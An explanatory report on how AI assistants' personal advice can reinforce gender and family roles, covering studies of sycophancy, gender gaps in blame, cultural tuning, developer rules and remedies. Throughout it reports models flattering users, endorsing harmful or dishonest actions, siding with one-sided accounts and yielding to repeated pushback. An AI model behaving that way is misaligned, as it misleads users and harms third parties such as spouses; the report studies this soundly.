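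The way someone presents a plan can also affect the answer. In *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, Kolb (2026) asked four models about the fake bus stops that some nursing homes use to calm residents with dementia. The answers contained fewer ethical safeguards when the user was an experienced ward manager whose team already supported the idea. That user also asked for help implementing it rather than an assessment, which may partly explain the difference. An eldest son who writes that "the family has agreed" his wife will look after his mother might get a similarly uncritical answer, but Kolb didn't test questions about families.

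A model may also fail to notice that a family arrangement places most of the work on women. In an example from *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), a family meets every New Year to divide the care of its older members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, because she feels the ritual pushes the same women into unpaid work. Her father says the ritual binds the family together. Models are asked to list the morally relevant features of the story, so their answers can show whether they recognise the unequal burden. They aren't asked what they would advise Anika to do.

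### The same model can push in both directions

In the negotiation audit by Born and colleagues, models gave parental leave and remote work more weight for women who had said nothing about children. In the dilemmas from Jeripity Venkata, models mostly supported a wife who wanted to keep her career. Both audits tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the same model can push a user towards a role that nobody mentioned and still support her when she objects to one.

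These results are less contradictory than they look. The wife told the model what she wanted, so it could build its answer around that. The job candidate gave no preferences, so the model could use only her name, her job and whatever it associated with women. If this explanation is right, a stated wish outweighs the stereotype but doesn't remove it. The tasks also differed, since the model ranked employment terms in one and gave advice on an open conflict in the other. A direct test would be to give the same model the job candidate's request again with one added sentence, such as "Company shares matter more to me than leave."

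If the explanation is right, assistants best protect users who already know what they object to, such as the wife, who has noticed the pressure on her and named it. The marketing manager who asks how to prepare for a negotiation doesn't know there is anything to contest, so she has no reason to write the sentence that would change the list.

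## Agreeing with the person who asks

Suppose the newly married woman's husband also asks an assistant for advice. He writes that her job is causing tension at home, that both families think she should stop, and that he wants to raise the subject in a way that will make her agree. He has stated and endorsed a role for his wife, not for himself. If the assistant helps him write an affectionate, persuasive message, it has agreed with its user, and she may give up her job as a result. This would still be role reinforcement, because the person pushed into a role doesn't have to be the one who asked for advice.

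The assistant hears only the husband's side. It can't ask his wife what she wants, and he has no particular reason to mention that the job took her years to get. Many role expectations also give one person authority over another, such as a husband over his wife or a mother-in-law over her son's wife. When the person with authority asks for advice, an agreeable answer adds to that authority.

Sycophancy is less worrying when someone endorses a role for herself, but it can still do harm. A wife who writes that she and her husband both want her at home might get a warm reply that leaves out the pension she would lose. She can't take that loss into account if nobody has mentioned it, so her decision is less considered than it could have been. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists such omissions as a form of sycophancy, along with "certainty matching", in which a model sounds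 as sure as the user does, whatever the evidence.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 to find out how often Claude does this. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, of which about 38,000 asked for personal guidance. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, although it had only the user's account.

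Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. At those rates, the extra pushback would add only about half a percentage point to the sycophancy rate in relationship conversations, so it explains very little of the 25% rate unless pushback has a much larger effect there. Anthropic also points to users' one-sided accounts, which seem a more likely main cause, though the study didn't test this.

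Pushback could still matter a great deal in a particular family. A husband who is used to obedience may argue with an assistant more readily than a wife who has learned to defer. If so, a model that yields to pushback will side with him more often. Nobody seems to have tested this. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) describes research in which repeated pushback got chatbots to say that the Earth is flat. AI companies have made substantial changes since that research, but a user's claim about what a wife owes her husband is much harder to check than the shape of the Earth.

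Anthropic used the patterns of pushback to write artificial conversations about relationships. It then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on these conversations, grading the model's answers against the company's written rules. In a later test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

That doesn't mean the 25% fell to 12.5%. The test was deliberately difficult. It used real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, and made the new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies, so its results are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, since many other things changed between the two models.

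The grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly. None of these measures deference to a role. The grader might well find no sycophancy if Claude told the husband frankly that his draft message sounds manipulative and suggested a gentler one, but still treated his wife's job as the problem to solve.

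The measure could even favor advice that encourages the wife to defer. If she says she won't resign and Claude urges her to think harder about her husband's feelings, Claude has pushed back against its user. A developer that trains a model to disagree more often could therefore make it both less sycophantic and more supportive of the role.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, came closer to measuring the problem by testing whether answers to personal questions accepted the assumptions in them. Eight models, all now old, accepted them in 90% of their answers, compared with 60% for human advisers. A mother-in-law who asks how to make her son's wife take her duties seriously assumes that those duties exist. An assistant that replies with five tips accepts that assumption without saying so.

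### How agreement changes a conflict

The computer scientist Myra Cheng began studying this kind of advice after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts, according to Stanford (2026). In the resulting *Science* article, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

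Researchers tested AI models on 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts. The models endorsed the user's action in 51% of the forum posts and 47% of the harmful or dishonest statements. On the general requests, the models' endorsement rate was 48% higher than the human rate of 39%.

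According to the article's headline figure, AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to mean 49 percentage points, because 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests, more than twice the human rate.

Cheng and her co-authors then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a model set up to either endorse or criticise their actions. The table compares people who got the sycophantic version with those who got the critical one.

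| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, "AI" or "human" adviser | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 50% of participants in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the critical condition. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference. Participants nevertheless rated those replies as better and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. Telling participants that the adviser was an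 AI didn't prevent these effects.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of being praised from the effect of being criticised. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval anyway. If an assistant tries to stay out of a family dispute by giving a husband a balanced list of considerations, he may still decide that it is on his side.

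Repairing a relationship also isn't always the right aim. In the imagined conflicts, forum users had already judged that the participant's character was at fault, so an apology made sense. But by the same measure, a wife who apologises for keeping her job would count as more willing to repair the relationship. The findings are most worrying when the person asking benefits from the role. If an assistant convinces the husband that he is right, he has less reason to change his behaviour, leaving his wife to do all the adjusting. The experiments didn't compare people of higher and lower standing, so it isn't known whether agreement affects both groups equally.

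### Harsher with men, gentler with women

The user's sex can also affect how far a model takes the user's side. In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test called GAMA-Bench from 1,298 conflict scenarios. The narrator behaves badly in every scenario, and each has a version that begins "I am a man" and another that begins "I am a woman". In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner, spends the money set aside for the bees' winter sugar on something else, and tells the partner to trust the narrator's vision.

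All ten models tested were harsher with men. In conflicts between partners, answers put the full blame on the narrator more often when the narrator was a man, by an average of 23 percentage points. GPT-5.4 did so in 90% of its answers to men and 68% of its answers to women. The gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. Answers to women contained more sympathetic explanation, while answers to men contained more condemnation and instruction. The gap in blame was also about 23 points in scenarios where the narrator interferes with a partner's career, as the husband in the opening example wants to do.

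Another language model scored the answers, but the scores seem reasonably sound. A second judge model agreed about the direction of the gap in 97.5% of comparisons, and three human annotators mostly agreed with the first judge on a sample of 200 pairs.

The meaning of the gap is less clear. In the scenarios about couples, changing the narrator from a man to a woman also changes the partner from a woman to a man. The models may be harsher with men who do wrong or more protective of women who are wronged, and the test can't separate the two. In conflicts with strangers and colleagues, where the other person's sex was unspecified, the gap in blame shrank to 6 points. The victim's sex could explain part of that drop, but these scenarios also involve different kinds of behaviour. In Bolzoni and Capraro's test, GPT-5.5 found abuse far more acceptable when the victim was a man, so at least one model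 responds to the victim's sex.

Treating women more gently can express a role expectation, even though it may benefit a woman in a single conversation. Suppose a woman says that she reads her boyfriend's messages while he sleeps. The assistant explains that she probably feels insecure and suggests that she share her fears with him. But it tells a man who says the same thing that he is violating his girlfriend's privacy and must stop. The assistant treats the woman as someone who acts on her feelings and needs reassurance, and the man as someone responsible for what he does. The gentler answer also disadvantages the woman's boyfriend, who has the same right to privacy as the man's girlfriend.

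The belief that women are fragile can lead people to excuse a woman in one situation and restrict her in another. A father who thinks his daughter needs protecting may forgive her quickly when she behaves badly, and for the same reason forbid her to take a job in another city. If she asks an assistant about the job and it dwells on her safety when it wouldn't do so for her brother, it is applying the same expectation. GAMA-Bench doesn't test whether a model that is lenient with women is also more cautious about their plans. To find out, a developer would have to ask the same models both kinds of question.

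### The same conflict from both sides

Presenting a conflict from each person's side shows whether a model is judging the conflict or siding with whoever describes it. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) did this with 1,000 conflicts from the same kind of Reddit forum. The models could reply only that the narrator was or wasn't at fault. The table shows how often each model told both narrators in a conflict that they weren't at fault.

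| Model | Consumer app | Developers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Most studies of sycophancy use the developers' interface, so they would underestimate how often three of these four models give ordinary users sycophantic answers. Klem and Peters can't tell which feature of the apps causes the difference.

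A model can tell both people in a conflict that they aren't at fault without contradicting itself, since sometimes neither is. In one published example, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner first. The model said the teenager wasn't at fault, then said the same of the mother when she told the story. The first verdict supports the expectation that a mother cooks before she goes out, and the second rejects it.

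The forum had sided with the teenager, so the test counts blaming the mother as the correct answer. The full post may have given good reasons to blame her. But the forum might have been more forgiving of a father who went out for drinks, in which case the test's correct answer would itself reflect a role expectation about mothers.

### A daughter-in-law and her mother-in-law

Suppose Priya, an accountant, lives with her husband Arjun in a house that belongs to his mother, Kamala. Kamala cooked for the family for thirty years, until arthritis made it painful to hold a pan. Priya has cooked dinner every weekday since the wedding, though she gets home at seven and Arjun, who doesn't cook, gets home at six. Last week she announced that she was stopping, and Kamala hasn't spoken to her since.

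Priya tells an assistant that she works full time, that her mother-in-law, Kamala, treats her like a servant, and that she is now getting the silent treatment. She doesn't mention Kamala's arthritis. A sycophantic assistant says that Kamala is controlling and that Priya owes her nothing. This supports Priya's refusal, but it rests on a guess about Kamala, whom the assistant knows only from Priya's complaint. Kamala might have been happy to pay for a cook. If Priya stops trying to talk to her, she may never find that out, and she still has to live in Kamala's house.

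Kamala tells the assistant that her son's wife, Priya, has stopped cooking without warning, that Kamala's own hands hurt too much to cook, and that she feels abandoned in her own home. She asks how to make Priya do her part, but doesn't mention Priya's working hours. A sycophantic assistant tells Kamala that her hurt is justified and that families depend on everyone doing their duty, then drafts a message reminding Priya of everything the family has done for her.

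An assistant that agrees with Priya encourages her to hold out, but she can ignore its advice. If it agrees with Kamala, it puts pressure on Priya to give in, and a message from Kamala, who owns the house, is much harder to ignore. Priya also can't correct what Kamala told the assistant, because she doesn't know they talked. If she goes back to cooking just to end the silence, the assistant has reinforced her role without having talked to her.

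Neither woman mentioned Arjun. An assistant that agrees with either of them treats dinner as something for the two women to settle. So does an assistant that suggests, as a compromise, that Priya cook every other night. It would help more to ask who else lives in the house, because Arjun is home an hour before his wife.

The assistant can be kind to Kamala without taking her side. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes empathy from sycophancy by whether the quality of the answer suffers, so a model can acknowledge what someone feels and still give sound advice. The assistant could say that losing the use of her hands must be hard and that the sudden refusal must have hurt. It could then help her ask the whole household for help with meals, and point out that Priya may see the matter differently after a full day's work.

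Hearing both women wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a model may treat the same evidence differently depending on who presents it. In *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, Lee (2026) gave six models a dispute in which a professor and a student each claimed that the other had struck first. One had a bruised face and a medical report, and the other claimed a broken foot but had no documents. When the student had the report, the models tended to protect the student. When the professor had it, that protection disappeared or reversed.

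A reversal is unsurprising, since the report supports whoever has it. It is more revealing that the models often protected both people equally when the professor had the report, which suggests that the student's weaker position affected their answers. Lee didn't test families, but the same effect could help Priya if a model treats a daughter-in-law as being in a weaker position too. Kamala is old and in pain, though, so a model might just as easily treat her as the one who needs protecting.

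Priya might instead describe herself as the one at fault. If she grew up believing that a good daughter-in-law cooks, she may write that she has been selfish and ask how to apologise. An assistant that agrees with her is then also agreeing with Kamala. One that reassures her that she did what was right for her contradicts what she said, but Cheng and colleagues count this as sycophancy too, because it validates her. Neither reply establishes whether she regrets refusing to cook or only how she announced it. The assistant could ask what she would want to do about dinner if Kamala weren't angry.

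## How training, cultural adaptation and developers' rules shape the advice

An assistant may ask Priya what she wants, take her side or take Kamala's, depending on how its developer trained and instructed it. A role expectation can enter the advice through the model's training text, the ratings of its answers, any tuning towards a particular culture, the developer's written rules, or stored facts about the user. Developers can also intervene at each point. Audits measure only the combined effect of these influences, so most explanations of where a particular slant came from are still conjecture.

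### Training text and ratings

Training text is often blamed for advice that reinforces social roles, and some evidence supports this. In the comparison of fictional workers with US employment statistics, the model already associated some mostly male occupations with women before fine-tuning, so later ratings can't have created that association. But none of the audits of pay, marriage or education traced any advice to the training text. To do that, a developer would have to change part of the text, retrain the model and repeat the audit.

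To train an assistant on human ratings, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people would choose. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers during training.

It therefore matters who the raters are. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose reward model on choices made by people in seven countries who had discussed controversial subjects with AI models. Guessing would pick the answer people preferred half the time. The reward model picked it 59% of the time on average, with 64% for South Africa but only 52% for Mexico. An assistant trained on its scores would learn very little about what the Mexican participants wanted.

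The researchers then trained a separate copy of the reward model on each country's ratings, which raised average accuracy only to 62%. Some of the remaining error must come from inconsistent ratings and the model's small size, but nationality still seems to be a weak guide to the answer an individual wants.

Oh and colleagues tried to improve on this by training models only on what was distinctive about each country, namely the choices that the general model would have predicted wrongly. This backfired, and the new models correctly predicted just 47% of each country's choices overall. Much like a stereotype, they captured what set people apart but lost much of what they shared with everyone else.

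The remedy was to give less weight to a choice the more strongly the general model disagreed with it. If *r* is the general model's score for an answer, each choice gets the weight

min(*e*<sup>(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected))/β</sup>, 1),

where β controls how quickly the weight falls. With β = 1, a choice counts for 37% of its full weight if the general model scored the rejected answer one point higher, and for 5% if it scored that answer three points higher. With some tuning, this method raised average accuracy to 63%.

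The formula ignores what the answers say and who rated them. If the general model scored an answer very low, the formula would give less weight to a rater's preference for it, whether the rater was a husband who liked an answer that sends wives home or a woman who liked an answer that supports her. Because Oh and colleagues compared countries rather than social roles, it is still a guess that raters' own role expectations shape the advice.

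### How survey answers become training targets

Training on local ratings is one form of cultural adaptation, which means training or prompting a model to match the values attributed to a group or country. Another form uses surveys. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, did this with the World Values Survey in four steps:

1. Take a real respondent and write a persona from that person's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.
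2. Put a survey question to the model and tell it to answer as the persona.
3. Treat the option the respondent chose as the correct answer, and adjust the model to make that option more likely.
4. Repeat this for many respondents, then test the model on people it wasn't trained on.

The training data covered 20 people in each of 14 countries and 31 questions, each worded three ways, for a total of 24,324 examples after cleaning. The six models are small and far weaker than the leading assistants.

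The researchers scored how closely a model's answers matched the real people's. On questions with ordered options, a near miss earned partial credit, so an answer one step away on a four-point scale counted as two-thirds right. Tuning improved the match for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

On the same measure, real people from different countries differed by 37.9 points on average. The models' answers for personas from different countries differed by 17.5 to 31.2 points before tuning and by less than 11 points after it. Once a model had learned from Nigerians and Russians separately, it therefore gave more similar answers for Nigerian and Russian personas than before.

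The next table shows how often each model gave the most common human answer, and how many different options it used per question.

| Model | Most common answer, before | After | Options used, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 40.9% | 47.6% | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 40.6% | 55.6% | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen 3 | 38.5% | 52.3% | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral | 40.2% | 54.8% | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.6% | 56.5% | 2.31 | 1.65 |
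| Llama 3 | 40.8% | 57.7% | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Real people | 50.0% | | 3.61 | |

Five of the six tuned models gave the most common answer more often than people do. Gemma and Qwen 2.5 gave almost everyone the same answer to each question.

That answer wasn't always the one most people gave. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents said "somewhat". Nearly all the tuned models said "not very much" every time, which only 27% of people had chosen. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a middling answer stays close to most people's views. But by their own scoring, "somewhat" would have been closer on average (about 0.80 against 0.74), so something else must explain the models' answer.

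Part of the narrowing comes from the test itself, which made each model give its single most likely answer. A model that has correctly learned that 55% of people like the persona choose one option and 45% choose another will still pick the first option every time. The untuned models used more options under the same setting, so tuning did have an effect, but the table probably exaggerates how much variety the models lost. Zhang and colleagues also propose, as an interpretation rather than a proven cause, that tuning squeezes cultural information into a small part of the network.

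The 31 questions covered trust, institutions, immigration, religion and politics, and none was about wives, ageing parents or caste. It is reasonable to expect the same result for role expectations, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Whom a national average leaves out

Suppose a group low in a country's social hierarchy makes up 15% of the population, and 90% of its members reject a rule about whom they may marry. If 70% of everyone else accepts the rule, then 61% of the country accepts it. A model tuned to the country's most common answer will give members of the restricted group advice that supports the rule, and its score for cultural accuracy will go up.

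More detailed personas could prevent this in principle, because the model could learn that members of the group disagree with one another. The personas in *Aligned but Flattened* included class, sex and education, but these details made little difference to the tuned models' answers.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the Nigerian respondents whom the models matched worst. The table gives that group's match score before tuning, after tuning on all 14 countries, and after tuning without the United States and Australia.

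| Model | Before | All countries | Without US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 51.5 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 47.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 |
| Mistral | 44.4 | 48.2 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.4 | 42.5 | 38.2 |

The loss that the paper's text describes across all model families appears only in the last column. With data from all the countries, three of the six models matched the group better than before. The largest loss was in Qwen 2.5, whose score fell by 27% even though its overall match with the survey improved.

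Zhang and colleagues say only that the group has particular socioeconomic attributes, so it isn't clear who these Nigerians are. They chose the group for its low scores, so if they chose it after tuning, some fall was to be expected. Still, the Qwen 2.5 result shows that a model can become more accurate about people in general while becoming much less accurate about some of them.

Women are about half of any country, and in the Pew survey 86% of Indian women agreed that a wife must always obey her husband. A model could reproduce that figure and still serve a particular wife badly. Wives who are content with the rule have little reason to ask an assistant about it, so a wife who does ask is probably less likely to agree with it than the survey suggests. Philosophers discuss a similar problem under the heading of minorities within cultures.

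Building a model for one country doesn't solve this either. BharatGPT, which was made for Indian settings, also rated marriages by caste.

### Rules for advising a Chinese child

A developer can write down what a culture expects instead of using survey answers. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, did this for KIDBench, a test of how models answer children aged 7 to 11. An LLM judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on several scales, including cultural alignment, for which it receives a list of rules for China, India, Nigeria or Pakistan. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, using sources such as UNICEF, Pew and an online guide called the Cultural Atlas.

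The list for China describes filial piety as important. In family conflicts, the judge must mark down answers that coach a child "to defy or directly confront parents" and prefer ways of seeking help that let the family save face. Because some Chinese parents regard hitting as a form of care, the judge should consider how severe the hitting is rather than treat any mention of it as shocking. The list is still strict about abuse, self-harm and danger. In every country, if a child may be suffering abuse, a good answer says that the child deserves safety and should tell a trusted adult.

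Suppose a ten-year-old girl in Chengdu writes that she washes the dishes every night while her brother plays games. Her parents say a girl should learn to keep house. She thinks it's unfair and asks what to do.

There is a good case for the rule here. She depends on her parents and can't leave, so if an assistant urged her to stand up for herself and the argument went badly, she would suffer the consequences. Her grandmother or class teacher might persuade her parents more easily than she could. The rule changes how she gets help but doesn't stop her from getting it.

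The first objection to the rule is that it is based on filial piety and applies because the child is in China. A rule based on the danger of confronting a parent would apply everywhere, since a child in Canada can face that danger too. The girl has already said that she objects to one expectation, and the judge is supposed to hold her to a second, that a good daughter doesn't challenge her parents.

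The rule is also vague in the cases where it matters. If an assistant suggests that she ask her mother whether she and her brother could take turns, one judge might call that direct confrontation and another might call it good manners. A judge who sees it as confrontation could give a higher score to an answer advising patience. The face-saving route might not help either, since her grandmother may believe even more firmly that girls should do the dishes.

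It can also be hard to tell an ordinary family conflict from abuse. Arif and colleagues examined 65 answers to questions in which a parent or relative might be harming the child. About a quarter recommended turning to a parent or family member without ruling out the person who might be responsible, and only 31% explicitly recommended someone who wasn't involved. That analysis wasn't about China, so the rule didn't cause the problem. But some models already send children back to their families, and it isn't clear that more encouragement to do so is needed.

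Other rules in the benchmark challenge hierarchies. Under the rules for India, answers should push back on the saying that boys don't cry and treat caste bullying as a present problem rather than history. The rules for Nigeria include a warning that a wealthy uncle or a titled pastor may be the abuser. So a cultural rule can describe a hierarchy accurately without requiring answers to defer to it. The Chinese rule would be easier to defend if it required the judge to mark down any step likely to get the child punished, whatever her country, and to reward answers that help her object safely.

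Arif and colleagues trained a small model, KIDLlama, partly on these rules, then asked three annotators from each country to compare its answers with those of a larger model, Qwen 3.6. The annotators didn't fully agree with one another. The Chinese annotators preferred KIDLlama in 64% of comparisons and Qwen in 21%, and called the rest ties. In Nigeria, two annotators preferred KIDLlama about 60% of the time, and the third only 6% of the time. The annotators worked from the researchers' cultural guidelines, so their approval is weak evidence that the guidelines are right. Arif and colleagues don't claim that it validates every rule.

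### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Large developers also publish general rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its public rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The revised Spec's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fairness isn't named among them, though harm minimisation and care could both cover it.

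*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length the passage most relevant to role-bound advice, which describes two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally, or aims only for immediate approval, is least useful in the cases where people most need it. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI wants the model to raise information and consequences the user may have overlooked, help the user reflect, and leave the decision to the user. The model must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made.

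This works well for some of the earlier cases. The assistant should tell the wife who wants to stay at home about the pension she would lose, and then help her resign if she still wants to. It should tell the marketing manager what company shares might be worth before she settles on a list of requests.

But someone still has to choose which overlooked consequences to mention, and role expectations can influence that choice. An assistant might mention family harmony to a wife who is thinking of working longer hours, and promotion to a husband considering the same thing. Both would get true information and decide freely, so neither answer would break the rule against deciding for the user. Together, though, the answers would steer the couple toward different choices.

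The case of the husband who wants help persuading his wife to resign is harder. Faithfulness to his intent is a reason to write the message, but care is a reason to ask about her first. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as attending to the circumstances of those affected. The five values don't settle how much her wishes should count when he is the user. Care also includes following relevant social norms, which presumably applies to the model's own behavior, but the relevant norm in this husband's family is that wives stop working.

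Mowshowitz makes the related criticism that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A more useful example would be a request where the family's norm, the user's wish and another person's interests all conflict.

Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the Spec's principles and rules of action. In the January 2026 version of the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to respect choices it wouldn't make itself, and describes paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. Anthropic also lists fairness and the safety of vulnerable groups among the many things Claude should weigh, and warns against flattening the world's diversity.

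Those aims conflict when Kamala asks how to make Priya cook. Respect for different ways of life is a reason to take the duty seriously, but fairness is a reason to ask why it falls to Priya and not Arjun. Anthropic leaves Claude to weigh the two. That may suit a problem with so many variations, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a particular answer broke a rule.

Models also don't always follow their developers' written rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 earlier models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' published statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. The developers' own models served as judges, which should have favored the models being tested.

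### What an assistant remembers

Suppose the newly married woman mentioned her wedding to an assistant in June, while asking about caterers. In December she asks how to prepare for a pay negotiation. If the assistant stored the fact about her wedding, that fact can influence its negotiation advice, even though she hasn't mentioned her marriage in the December conversation.

Newsroom America reports that the revised Spec has a new section on how memories and earlier conversations should inform a model's understanding of what a person intends and prefers. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adjust to this information without overgeneralising, shouldn't let old context override the details of a request, and should use the information silently or naturally where possible.

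The warning against overgeneralising fits the woman's case, because a wedding is poor evidence that she wants parental leave more than shares. Using the wedding without mentioning it is riskier. This spares users a tedious list of everything the assistant remembers, but if the wedding leads the assistant to rank leave first, she won't know. A short note such as "I put leave first because you married recently" would let her correct the assumption.

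There is little evidence on how often this happens. The audit by Tonneau and colleagues used stored notes only to signal race. A direct test would store a note about the same wedding for a woman and a man, then compare the lists they get six months later.

### Ignoring identity cues

The simplest remedy would be for the assistant to ignore anything that reveals who is asking, but this is hard to do. Deleting names would have left most of the gender difference in the Italian degree audit. Telling models to be fair also didn't reliably help in the hiring tests by Gerszberg and colleagues.

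Ignoring cues about identity can also do harm when identity matters to the answer. A model that ignored age, for example, would explain sex or medicine to an eight-year-old the same way it would to a nurse. KIDBench gives a rough measure of how much cues about age improve answers for children. Models answered the same questions with no sign that the user was a child, with hints in the wording, and with an instruction stating the child's age. Compared with no sign, hints raised the average score by 0.89 points on a five-point scale, and stating the age raised it by 1.67. However, the judge marked every answer by standards for children, so answers written for an adult were bound to score badly.

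Caste matters in the same way to a couple who may face violence, although it doesn't tell the assistant what either of them wants.

### Asking first, or showing everyone the same options

An assistant can ask about the user's aims instead of guessing them. None of the audits described so far measured whether asking first removes the slant from the advice. The closest evidence is from the counselling study by Adamczyk and colleagues, where class labels mattered much less once the model had a student's marks and attendance record, though these are not the same as the student's aims.

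An assistant has to ask everyone the same questions. If it asks women whether they plan to have children and men what salary they want, the role expectation has moved from its answers to its questions. In the job negotiation, it could ask both women and men, "What would you most like to change about this offer?"

Some users will answer with their family's wishes because they have never separated those wishes from their own. The question suggested for Priya, what she would want if Kamala weren't angry, can help them tell the two apart. It won't always work, and an assistant that keeps asking until it hears a more independent answer is ignoring the one the user already gave.

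An assistant could also show everyone the same options. The marketing manager and her male counterpart would both see pay, shares, leave and remote work, with a line on the typical trade-offs of each. The assistant wouldn't have to guess anything about either of them, and the list would help people who don't know what they could ask for.

Someone still has to choose the list that everyone gets. The default may already be close to what a more privileged user gets, as in the Italian and Indian audits. If a developer gave everyone that default, women could get the men's list, and a father who wanted leave would still find it near the bottom. Randomizing the order would prevent any one group's priorities from always coming first.

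A list given to everyone can include help meant for particular groups if it states who qualifies. "If your family earns less than this amount, you can apply without a fee" is useful to a poor student and takes a rich one five seconds to read. As with asking first, no one has yet measured how this changes the advice people act on.

### Training a model to behave differently

Targeted training is the best supported of these remedies, though not for role reinforcement itself. Anthropic's training on relationship conversations coincided with a halving of sycophancy in a difficult test. KIDLlama's training also had the effect Arif and colleagues intended.

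KIDLlama's developers began with answers from several stronger models, had an LLM judge criticise them, and revised them twice. They kept only answers with full marks, which left 22,097 examples. They trained KIDLlama on these, then on the scores and criticisms of a smaller judge. This second stage raised its cultural alignment score for China from 4.48 to 4.96. In a separate check of advice about trusted adults, all 16 of KIDLlama's answers named another safe person to turn to if the first wasn't suitable, while none of the original model's answers did.

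The same judge shaped the training and scored most of the results, so KIDLlama's high scores partly reflect training to match that judge's preferences. Human comparisons provide some independent support. Three people compared KIDLlama with Qwen 3.6 on 90 general questions, and each preferred KIDLlama more often, choosing it on 53 to 56 questions and Qwen 3.6 on 27 to 37.

This kind of training improves advice only if the rules it teaches are good. The procedure that taught KIDLlama to name a safe adult also rewarded it for following the rule about confronting Chinese parents. A developer could presumably train a model to follow a caste rule just as well.

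To reduce advice based on inferred roles, a developer could train a model on pairs of requests that differ only in a name, and reward it when the two answers differ no more than two answers to an identical request would. The studies described here don't include such an experiment. A model could earn that reward by giving everybody the same narrow advice, as the tuned models in *Aligned but Flattened* gave one answer for almost everyone. The developer would also need to check that the advice still changes when a user says she prefers company shares to time off.

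## Whether the advice changes what people do

Retraining a model to treat women and men alike is worth the effort only if its advice affects what they do. The claim that AI advice keeps women in traditional roles has three parts: the advice differs between women and men, people follow it, and their lives or society change as a result. The audits of pay, marriage and education provide plenty of evidence that the advice differs. There is some evidence that people follow AI advice in general, but very little about advice shaped by a social role. There appears to be no direct evidence yet that such advice has changed anyone's pay, marriage or share of the housework.

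### How often people say they follow AI advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most participants discussed a problem of their own with health, work or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice.

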